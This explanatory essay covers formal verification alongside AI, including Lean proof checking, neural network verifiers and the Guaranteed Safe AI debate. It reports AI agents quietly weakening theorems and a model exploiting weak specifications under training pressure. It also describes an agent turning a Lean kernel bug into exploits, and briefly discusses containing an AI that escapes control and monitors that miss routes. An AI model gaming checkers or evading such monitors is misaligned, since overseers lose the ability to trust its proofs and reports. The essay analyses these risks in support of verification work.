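Lean also provides a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It confirms that the submitted theorem is the one requested and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it has the kernel check an exported copy of the proof. It would stop an agent that quietly weakens a theorem, as the agents of Rinard and Spiwack did. It also protected users from Hulin's bug, because the malicious program never runs alongside the kernel that decides whether to accept the proof, but it did not catch Kumar's bug. According to Lean, an exported proof can still trigger some kernel bugs, so cautious users should also run an external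 checker.

A list of the axioms a proof depends on is easier to obtain and exposes many problems. For the false proof of Fermat's theorem, the list includes an extra axiom that appears whenever a proof relies on compiled code, which will make a reader who knows what it means suspicious. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, judged that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also described a trick that needs no extra axiom. If the assumptions placed before a theorem contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. In December 2025, he thought such tricks had been rare.

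None of these checks would have helped Tan, because the specification was too weak from the beginning. The reward function already compared the specification before and after, and the model had left it unchanged.

Specifications need testing too. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes small random changes to a verified program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If a damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts respectively to find a change that disabled the handling of repeated requests but still passed. The researchers also tested the specification on its own, proving that it allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation.

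A computer can do this kind of search unaided, so such searches should get easier as proofs do. But a search shows only that the specification leaves something unspecified. A person still has to decide whether that matters, and IronFleet's developers and auditors disagreed about it.

The audits show that mistakes can be hard to spot in the statement of a theorem, which supporters of machine-written proofs often say is the only part people need to read. Fonseca and colleagues, who knew the subject well, did not notice at first that IronFleet's specification left out repeated requests. The mistake in Chapar's sample program was a single wrong word. The audits suggest that someone other than the specification's writer should test it.

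Reading the statement also doesn't show whether the code around the proof is correct, but ordinary testing works well there. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. One person with an agent found both faults in lean-zip in a weekend.

### When a checker can replace trust in the model

Von Hippel argued for checking an AI's work on the grounds that a person with a checked proof doesn't need to know whether the model is trustworthy. This is nearly right for a model that merely makes mistakes. According to Lean's notes, the three bugs from September all require a deliberately constructed input, so such a model is very unlikely to trigger one by accident.

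Training can push a model to get proofs accepted by any means. Tan's model found weak specifications without being told to look for them, and the same pressure could lead a stronger model to a bug in the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a wager on whether this will happen. The bettor who expects it points out that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He also finds it unclear whether OpenAI discovered all its Lean bugs on purpose, though Lean's notes attribute them to deliberate adversarial testing. Either way, an OpenAI agent turned one of the bugs into working exploits, so models have the necessary skill.

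People can do without trust in the model under these conditions:

- someone has read the theorem, and every definition and assumption it uses, and is satisfied that they mean the right thing;
- the model cannot change any of these afterwards;
- the check runs separately from any code the model wrote, preferably with more than one kernel;
- the program people run is the one in the theorem, and the code and hardware beneath it behave as the proof assumes.

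The last condition does not apply to a theorem in pure mathematics, so a checker can replace trust more completely in mathematics than in software. In the two older audits, most faults in verified software violated this condition.

Rinard's compiler fell short of the first condition as well, because he had only scanned the definitions that its proof takes for granted.

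## Attempts to prove properties of AI systems

The theorems discussed so far are about programs that people or AI systems wrote. Proving properties of a trained network, or of a machine that contains one, is a separate problem, and researchers were working on it well before language models could write proofs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described the difficulties from the standpoint of formal methods.

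### Five challenges for a car that brakes itself

Besides a specification, a verifier needs a mathematical description of the system and another of its environment.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. A neural network detects and classifies objects in the camera's images, and a controller applies the brakes when the car gets too close to one. They name five challenges:

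1. The environment is hard to describe. Designers can't list every road user the car will meet or predict what each will do. If their description allows any behaviour at all, the verifier will report crashes that could never happen. If they learn probabilities from traffic data instead, these are only estimates.
2. Parts of the system have no specification. For the network that recognises pedestrians, engineers have only labelled images.
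3. The learned part is hard to describe in a form that a verifier can handle. The networks used for this example had up to 60 million parameters, and their input is a stream of images. A system that keeps learning may also change after someone has verified it.
4. The usual way to verify something large is to split it into parts and verify each against its own specification. This breaks down if one of the parts is a camera network without a specification.
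5. Ideally, engineers would build the system to be correct from the start. But suppose one network interprets camera images, another interprets laser scans, and each meets its specification under certain assumptions. There is no general theory of when combining them makes the car more reliable.

For the second challenge, the three researchers suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car rather than the network. "Keep a safe distance from everything on the road" can be specified without defining a pedestrian in pixels. The proof then depends on how well the designers described the road, as McCarthy's proof about safe landings depended on a theory of pilots and radios. The researchers also expect that some situations will always lack a guarantee, so the car will need safeguards while it runs.

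### How a neural network verifier works

Most research has dealt with narrower properties, which relate a network's inputs directly to its outputs. The usual example, drawn from the earlier discussion of adversarial examples, is that changing a photograph by less than a certain amount should not change the label the network gives it.

A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In many networks, each neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. If we know the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But some neurons may switch between on and off as the input varies. If the states of n neurons are unknown, there are up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about a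 billion for n = 30.

Using bounds takes less computation and still covers many cases at once. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It is fast, but it ignores how the values depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic lets the two terms vary separately between 0 and 1 and returns the range −1 to 1.

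Verifiers therefore combine better bounds with a limited amount of splitting into cases. Suppose a tiny network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5.

- With interval arithmetic, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the upper bound is 1. This is too loose.
- Linear bounds replace each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least (x − 0.5)/2. When we subtract, x cancels out and leaves an upper bound of 0.75, which is still too loose.
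- Now we split on the first neuron. If x is negative, both terms are 0. If x is positive, the first term is x and the second is at least x − 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. The property holds in both cases.

We had to split on only one of the two neurons, which gave two cases instead of four. This method, branch and bound, splits only where the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds. If the property is false, the search can find an input that violates it.

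An early verifier of this kind was Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to ReLU networks, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every ReLU network would also be a fast method for every SAT problem. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and extra neurons force it to be either 0 or 1. For instance, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network can then reach a certain output only if some choice of values makes the formula true.

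This result, like the undecidability of program verification, is about the worst case. In practice, the question is how large a network people can verify, and for which properties.

### The 2025 verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives the best measurements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

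Many of the properties concern small changes to images, but some are more like ordinary specifications. A network that estimates how many records a database query will return should give a larger estimate for a larger input. Another network predicts how long an aircraft component will last, and its prediction must stay within a given range when the sensor readings are within certain limits. People can state such properties because each input is a number with a known meaning.

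The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. That includes 1,082 counterexamples, so in 42% of the solved cases the network didn't have the property. Its results also varied a lot between groups of problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
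| Image transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The 1,080 problems about the tiny text classifiers inflate the overall score. The winner solved 92% of the other problems. The transformers and VGGNet16 were in a separate track for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include.

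Verifiers now perform much better on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used in 2017, when some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2025 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Users of MATLAB, an engineering program, can now run the winning verifier on these networks by following MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

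The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner solved all 18 problems set for it, but some of these allowed changes to only one pixel, which probably left most neurons in a fixed state. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and the winner failed on more than a third of their problems. In the transformer problems, every pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range. The winner's developers had proposed these problems and left out any that a simpler method could easily prove. Transformers also contain operations other than ReLU that are harder to bound.

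### Can anyone check the verifiers?

A second kernel can recheck a proof that Lean accepts, but users of neural network verifiers mostly have to trust the tool's answer. Some of those answers were wrong in 2025. SoundnessBench is a set of 50 problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall in that year's competition, reported 12 of these properties as proved, and another tool reported 18.

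Rounding is part of the trouble. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. They therefore counted the results twice, exactly and with a tolerance of a millionth. A tool called NNV did best on the CIFAR-100 networks by the exact count, with 190 of 200 properties proved, but 19 of those claims were wrong when the tolerance was applied.

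The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, network verification lacks the exact checker that makes it safe to let a language model guess. The VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists the next competition for July 2026, so newer tools may have improved on these figures.

### What people could prove about a language model

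The model that He and colleagues trained to write seL4 proofs has seven billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. It is still about 50 times the size of VGGNet16 and more than 90,000 times the size of the transformers for which the best verifier failed to solve a third of the problems.

Even with a fast enough verifier, somebody would need a property to prove. Some properties are easy to state but not very useful, such as that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1. We could also state precisely that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model output a certain password, even though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, too many to test. But a model with this property could still reveal the password by spelling out its letters in words. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly the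 answers that help someone build a weapon.

The competition's text-classifier problems come closest to testing a useful property of language. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. Its developers took a set of such questions and generated variants of each by changing letters, words or whole sentences. A language model then converted every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing all the variants of a question.

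This is a formal property, and the winner determined whether it held in each of the 1,080 boxes. In 60% of them, it found a point that the classifier got wrong. The proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produced the numbers. A box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, and may leave out phrasings of the question that nobody generated.

People can state exactly what Donaldson suggests proving about the software that runs a language model, but that is a proof about code.

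### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would prove that an AI system is safe in the world, not just that a network has some property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a position paper whose many authors include Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. It describes a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it;
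- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, and which other people can audit.

For the braking car, the world model would cover the brakes, the road and the people nearby. The specification might limit the chance of a collision per hour of driving, since the paper calls for quantitative guarantees. The paper argues that AI safety needs this approach and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

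Small versions of this already work. One group of problems in the 2025 competition concerns controllers for nine simple machines, each described by two to six numbers such as position and speed. The developers combined the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into a single network. The property to prove is that every state counted as safe is within the machine's limits, and that a machine in a safe state stays in one. The winner solved all 12 of these problems. Another group concerns a small flying drone and replaces the equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof about the drone is only as good as that approximation.

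The British research funder ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pursues the larger goal, but it has changed course twice. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) relaxed the demand for proven bounds and also allowed probability estimates guaranteed to become correct only in the limit, provided that developers train the system against adversarial cases. In a larger shift, ARIA later moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for writing and checking formal descriptions. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives two reasons for this shift. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" had become less likely.

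The new version lists software verification first among its applications. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also announces eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The programme began with proofs about AI, but much of its effort now goes into using AI to write proofs.

### The objections

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a supporter of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as its most substantial critics. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for randomised testing, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

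He thinks even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully, and the competition results support him. He also calls a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact "completely irrelevant", which is too strong. Rounding caused real errors in the competition, but allowing for it changed only a small share of the leading tools' verdicts and none of the winner's. Rounding may matter more in larger networks, where more rounding errors add up.

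He objects that the world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to argue that the model is accurate instead of arguing that the AI system is safe. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

This is Fetzer's objection applied to a much harder case. Barwise's answer, that people have good evidence for their models of computers, doesn't extend to models of viruses or voters. Supporters of the proposal have suggested requiring proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, and critics often use this example. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does. Even with a perfect theory of biology, people would need to measure the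 particular body or place they applied it to.

The critics also doubt that other people could check such a guarantee. Anyone can check a mathematical proof by running a kernel on it, but the owner of a DNA machine can't easily tell whether its wiring matches the machine in the proof, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering.

### The replies

One answer is that supporters have proposed narrower goals. A machine that provably refuses to make listed pathogens needs a reliable way to check requests against the list, but not a theory of the human body. A chip that provably stops working after a set time doesn't need such a theory either. These goals are better because people can state them precisely, but they protect against less. A list of known pathogens won't include a new one, and comparing sequences becomes difficult if someone orders a pathogen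 in pieces.

Another answer is that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. Engineers who can't predict what a pedestrian will do may assume that the pedestrian could move in any direction at up to ten metres per second. A car that is safe under that assumption is also safe around real pedestrians, whose movements are much more limited. However, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had already pointed out that very cautious assumptions produce too many false alarms to be useful.

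A reader of the reply to the critics asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. We can put an upper limit on how fast a person runs, but no one has proposed a comparable limit on what a person might do after talking to a persuasive machine. We could assume that the person might do anything, but then almost no conversation would count as safe. Such guarantees therefore look plausible for machines with few, well-understood effects, but not for systems that talk to people.

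### Proving the software around the model

Some people who work on formal methods for AI safety accept most of these objections and argue only for proofs about the ordinary software that an AI system would have to break or pass through to do harm. They don't try to prove anything about the trained network or to write down human values as a specification.

One use of formal methods is to strengthen important software, such as the programs for logging in to remote computers. An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's control would have a harder time attacking other machines if the software protecting them had no exploitable bugs. This has value even if no AI system ever escapes, because human attackers exploit the same bugs.

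A second use is containment, which takes von Hippel's method further. The AI system may act only by submitting code with a checked proof that the code meets a specification. Containment works best for code that only takes an input and returns an output. Specifications are much harder to write for code that sends messages or changes files, because its effects depend on everything else connected to the computer.

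Those who make this case treat a proof as one layer of defence among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out a route, as OpenAI's monitor left out the package registry. A system might also use a physical effect outside the specification, for example by leaking information through the time a computation takes.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of the models. Ordinary programs can't match learned systems at the tasks learned systems do best, so people will keep using learned systems and will have to deal with their risks. He is also sceptical of building only "tools" that answer questions and take no actions, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by putting it in a loop that requests the best next action and carries it out. His criticism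 doesn't undermine the narrower case for using AI to write verified software, because its supporters don't offer it as a complete solution.

### Why computing power has helped less here

More computing power has helped network verifiers. The leading tools in 2025 calculate bounds on graphics processors, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the best ones have converged on combining this method with branch and bound. NeuralSAT also uses clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. As in SAT solving, better algorithms have made better use of faster computers. But the gains are far smaller than those from letting language models write proofs about code.

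Verifiers have fallen behind partly because neural networks grow along with computing power. Faster computers don't add code to the seL4 microkernel, but they do let companies train larger models, and the number of parameters in those models has grown much faster than the number verifiers can handle.

Proofs about conventional programs can also draw on the programmer's reasoning. Programmers write a loop expecting some property to stay true while it runs, and a language model can often guess that property, called an invariant, from the code. The invariant then lets the proof cover every case at once. Nobody chose a trained network's parameters for reasons that a prover could recover, so a verifier has to compute bounds and check cases separately. If researchers learned to explain how networks reach their outputs, they might find a usable invariant.

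A proof also requires the property to be true. When a proof about code fails because of a bug, the programmer can fix the bug, as happened with many of the systems described earlier. A network that violates its property needs retraining, which may introduce violations elsewhere. In one group of competition problems, about networks that classify small pictures, the winner proved 22 properties and found counterexamples to 131. The best prospect may be to train networks to be easier to verify from the start, which is the fifth of the 2016 challenges. Several groups in the competition did this, for example by computing bounds during training and adjusting the parameters to tighten them. Making networks easier to verify involves compromises. For example, the transformers in the table, which their developers made small and shallow to give verifiers a chance, classify only about 60% of ordinary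 test images correctly.

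## Surveys, industrial use and public funding

Kleppmann expected that once AI could write proofs, culture would hold formal verification back more than technology would. Experiments on provers can't test this, because developers may ignore a tool that works. The best evidence about opinion comes from two surveys of what people in the field saw as the obstacles, both done shortly before language models could help.

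### What leading experts thought in 2020

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 170 prominent people in formal methods, and 130 answered, including Tony Hoare and two other Turing Award winners. The respondents had spent much of their careers in the field, so their answers show the views of its supporters rather than those of programmers.

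The supporters were fairly modest about formal methods. About 38% said people could definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without them. 64% called their effect on industrial software development a partial success, 29% a partial failure and only 3% a success.

For the question about what limits adoption in industry, each expert could choose up to 12 items from a list. These are some of the results:

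| Obstacle | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are poorly integrated into the design process | 66.9% |
| They take a long time to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers don't know about them | 57.7% |
| They cost too much, with no immediate benefit that people can see | 26.9% |
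| Other ways of improving software work better | 13.1% |

Cost, the subject of Kleppmann's prediction, comes low on this list. But 86% of the experts thought that formal methods pay for themselves sooner or later, so they had little reason to name cost as the problem. Training and slow learning also add to the cost, and language models may reduce both.

The experts also shared some of the outside criticism. Seventy percent chose scalability, through more efficient verification algorithms, as a research priority. Two thirds agreed that most academic researchers put too little effort into usable, robust tools. In their comments, they often blamed universities and funders for rewarding new publications over maintained software, which is also Donaldson's complaint.

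Few of the experts foresaw the models that Donaldson describes as a step change, which arrived about five and a half years after the survey. None expected a major breakthrough within two years, 12% expected one within five and 18% within ten, while a third did not really expect one at all. Asked whether AI or quantum computing would replace formal methods, 93% thought it unlikely, but 38 experts commented that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other. One sceptic objected that AI is wrong in 10 to 25% of cases, though that would be a very good error rate for a program whose every answer goes to a proof checker.

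### A survey of users

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) surveyed a wider group for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*. They advertised a questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and through personal contacts, and the final version of their paper covers 216 answers collected between August 2017 and March 2019. Half of the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants. They estimate that only 1 to 2% of the people they reached replied, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so.

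Respondents rated each of seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough challenge. They rated scalability the toughest, followed by skills and education. People who had used formal methods in engineering practice worried more about scalability than those who knew them only from a course or a laboratory.

They considered proof maintenance the least difficult of the seven, which is surprising given the experience of the seL4 team and of Amazon's engineers with Dafny. The kind of method they used partly explains this result. Users of theorem provers often rated maintenance as tough, while users of model checking, who have few proofs to maintain, seldom did.

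Most respondents thought formal methods useful but hard to use. In every application domain listed, more people intended to use them in future than had already used them, though these intentions are weak evidence of what they later did. Their strongest motive was private interest, and few were under pressure from a regulator.

### Surveys since language models

There appears to be no 2025 or 2026 survey of how formal methods practitioners use language models. Donaldson reports that researchers in formal methods and programming languages now routinely formalise their definitions and results in Lean or Rocq, which only a few specialised groups would have tried some years ago. He is well placed to notice this, but it is one person's impression of an academic community.

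The closest survey is about mathematics. For *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), Collins, Frieder and colleagues questioned 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025, before coding agents became popular. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about what they wanted, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalising a proof. But 18 wanted to keep control of the creative or strategic decisions, and four never wanted to use AI. The most common frustration was unreliability, which 73% of the regular or occasional users mentioned.

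Collins and colleagues also ran a small experiment. Seven people who knew some Lean each received six theorems with ordinary written proofs, and had to translate both statement and proof into Lean. They could use any tools for three of the six. Access to tools raised the chance of a correct result by about 30 percentage points, though with so few people the true figure could be from 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on the time taken. One participant, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, left nearly everything to AI and got one of the six theorems right. Today's agents would do better, but they might produce a valid proof of a statement that such a user has mistranslated.

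### How engineers work with a verifier

*On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experienced users of Dafny, conducted between September 2024 and March 2025. Half of them had verified at least 10,000 lines of code, in areas such as cryptography, storage and compilers. The paper still describes verifiers like Dafny as sparsely used in real-world development, because they take so much effort to apply.

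One interviewee gave the example of a function that takes a price and a percentage discount. Dafny could not prove that the result is never negative until the programmer added a hint about multiplication, which a language model could probably supply. The specification also didn't require the result to be no larger than the original price, and Dafny could not detect that omission.

Engineers therefore still rely on tests and code review to find mistakes in specifications. Kleppmann hoped that verification would let people skip reviewing code, but Mugnier and colleagues found that it gave reviewers more to read. Reviewers had to check changes to the specification and the program, as well as the code that Dafny generates in another language. Interviewees with a background in formal methods tended to focus on the specification, while those who had started as software engineers tended to focus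 on the code that would run.

Two of the engineers connected requirements to code by first writing each requirement in English, with fixed meanings for words such as "must" and "may". A tool copied these sentences into the program as comments, and the engineers translated each one into a formal condition. They found this very effective, but it was expensive to set up and maintain. AI could do some of the copying and translating, though someone would still have to compare the English and formal versions.

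The software engineers in the group also liked that verification let them optimise aggressively, because the verifier would detect if a change broke something. This could appeal to teams that would never verify a program for safety alone.

### Cedar and SymCrypt

Amazon's Cedar, a language for authorization rules such as who may open a given file, is in production. It is separate from the company's authorization engine in Dafny. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides any rule permitting it. Customers, however, run a program written in Rust, so the engineers combine the proofs with fuzzing. They run the model and the Rust program on large numbers of random inputs and compare the answers. The evidence for the production code therefore comes partly from tests.

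The Cedar model and its proofs are public, so anyone can recheck them in Lean. Outsiders can't as easily check how much the work has saved Amazon. The core proofs date from 2023 and 2024, before AI models were much help, so Cedar shows that a large company found it worthwhile to verify a small, security-critical component without that help.

In 2025 Microsoft announced that it was rewriting parts of SymCrypt, Windows's cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying them. Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the team proves that it computes what the cryptographic standard prescribes. This connects proof and code more closely than Cedar does, because the theorem is about a translation of the code itself, but the translator and the Rust compiler must then be trusted. The announcement described work in progress on particular algorithms. It is unclear how much AI contributes to these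 proofs.

Both are good candidates for verification because cryptographic standards are precise and an authorization rule either permits a request or doesn't. Neither company has had to specify anything comparable to the 3,000 pay rates of the French railways.

### Public money for proofs written with AI

In May 2026 the British agency ARIA invited proposals for using AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. Donaldson quotes its premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". ARIA wants the teams it funds to build production-quality, security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties, and to attempt more ambitious work than they could without AI.

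The premise is correct for checked proofs but not for AI-written specifications. Donaldson himself advises particular care before letting AI write both the specifications and the proofs, and he recommends testing specifications by fuzzing, among other methods.

He has an interest in the matter, since ARIA's call funds Keystone, his project with colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. They plan to build verified software for serving language models, and have only just begun. Serving software handles requests from many customers on the same graphics processor, so a fault could let one customer see another's data, or let a malicious request stop the service for everyone.

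The hard part is proving that fast software still computes the model's exact mathematical function. To save time and memory, the software scatters a conversation's intermediate results across small blocks of memory, reuses earlier work when two prompts begin with the same text, and adds new requests to a batch while others are still running. Each of these techniques could mix up two customers' data. The specification must also account for rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Even when every output is correct, an unusually fast reply might let a customer infer that somebody else recently sent the same opening text, so the team would need a separate privacy property to rule that out.

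DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds related work. Its TRACTOR programme pays for tools that automatically translate C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors without anyone having to write a proof. Another programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary software developers produce and maintain proofs as part of their normal work, which addresses the obstacles that experts named most often in 2020. A third, expMath, is about AI for research mathematics. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that TRACTOR already shows that large-scale translation is practical with AI, but that the translations still have to be verified.

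### Galois and the case against patching

Galois argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that more customers should want proofs. The company sells formal methods research and engineering, often to government agencies, so it would benefit if they did. It reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use the same models to search for bugs, and they need only one that the defenders missed.

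This changes both sides of Kleppmann's comparison between the cost of bugs and the cost of proofs. Bugs become more expensive if attackers find them faster. But AI also makes it cheaper to find and fix bugs without any proof, as Mozilla did, so verification has to compete with much better testing. The auditors of verified software found plenty of bugs in the code around the proofs, so Galois goes too far in calling a proof the last patch a system will need.

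Galois's plan has three parts, which it calls Measure, Hone and Protect. The first is to build benchmarks that track the quality of AI-written proofs over time, the second is to improve and connect verification tools, and the third is to verify critical systems. The measurements could help test Sutton's argument, because Galois wants to learn which areas improve with larger models alone and which need additional engineering. Galois sells verification, so it would be better if someone with no commercial interest in it repeated the measurements.

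For the second part, the company points out that there are dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C, and that a theorem based on one usually can't be combined with a theorem based on another. Faster proving could make this problem worse. If agents produce thousands of proofs in separate frameworks, engineers will still struggle to draw conclusions about a system that uses several of them.

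### Mathematics as a comparison

Mathematicians also have too much material to check. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Refereeing them all would take years, but readers of those with Lean proofs need to check only the statement and its definitions.

*ProofStudio* (2026), a paper about a website that gives access to five proof assistants, notes that other researchers have found discrepancies between AI-written arguments in ordinary language and their formal versions. A manuscript may therefore claim more than was proved in Lean.

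OpenAI has warned that the results in the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). These results are best treated as unverified claims until mathematicians have examined them.

Even the checked results are evidence only of what a company's model can produce, not that most mathematicians have changed how they work. Mathematics is also an easier case than software, which may need new proofs when customers ask for new features.

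### Whether verification has become common

How widely formal methods are used depends partly on what counts as one. Garavel and colleagues consulted experts, some of whom counted type checking and simple static analysis, which programmers use every day. Several said that once a formal methods tool succeeds, people give it another name. Chip designers also routinely use solvers to check that two circuits are equivalent.

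Proving that a program meets a specification of what it should do is still unusual in ordinary software development. The interviews with Dafny users ended before the models of late 2025 were released, so they don't cover any change those models may have caused. But Galois, in a post written on the assumption that AI has made proofs abundant, still calls verified systems "rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another". Galois may have a commercial interest in reporting a boom, but it also has one in describing a problem it could solve.

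Practice may be changing faster than anyone has measured. One of the experts in 2020 suggested judging the influence of formal methods by job offers, sales of tool licences and research contracts, and saw no big impact by those measures. Research contracts have since increased, at least in Britain. Comparable figures for jobs and licences in 2026 would show whether companies now pay for verification themselves or whether it still depends mainly on public funders and a few very large firms.
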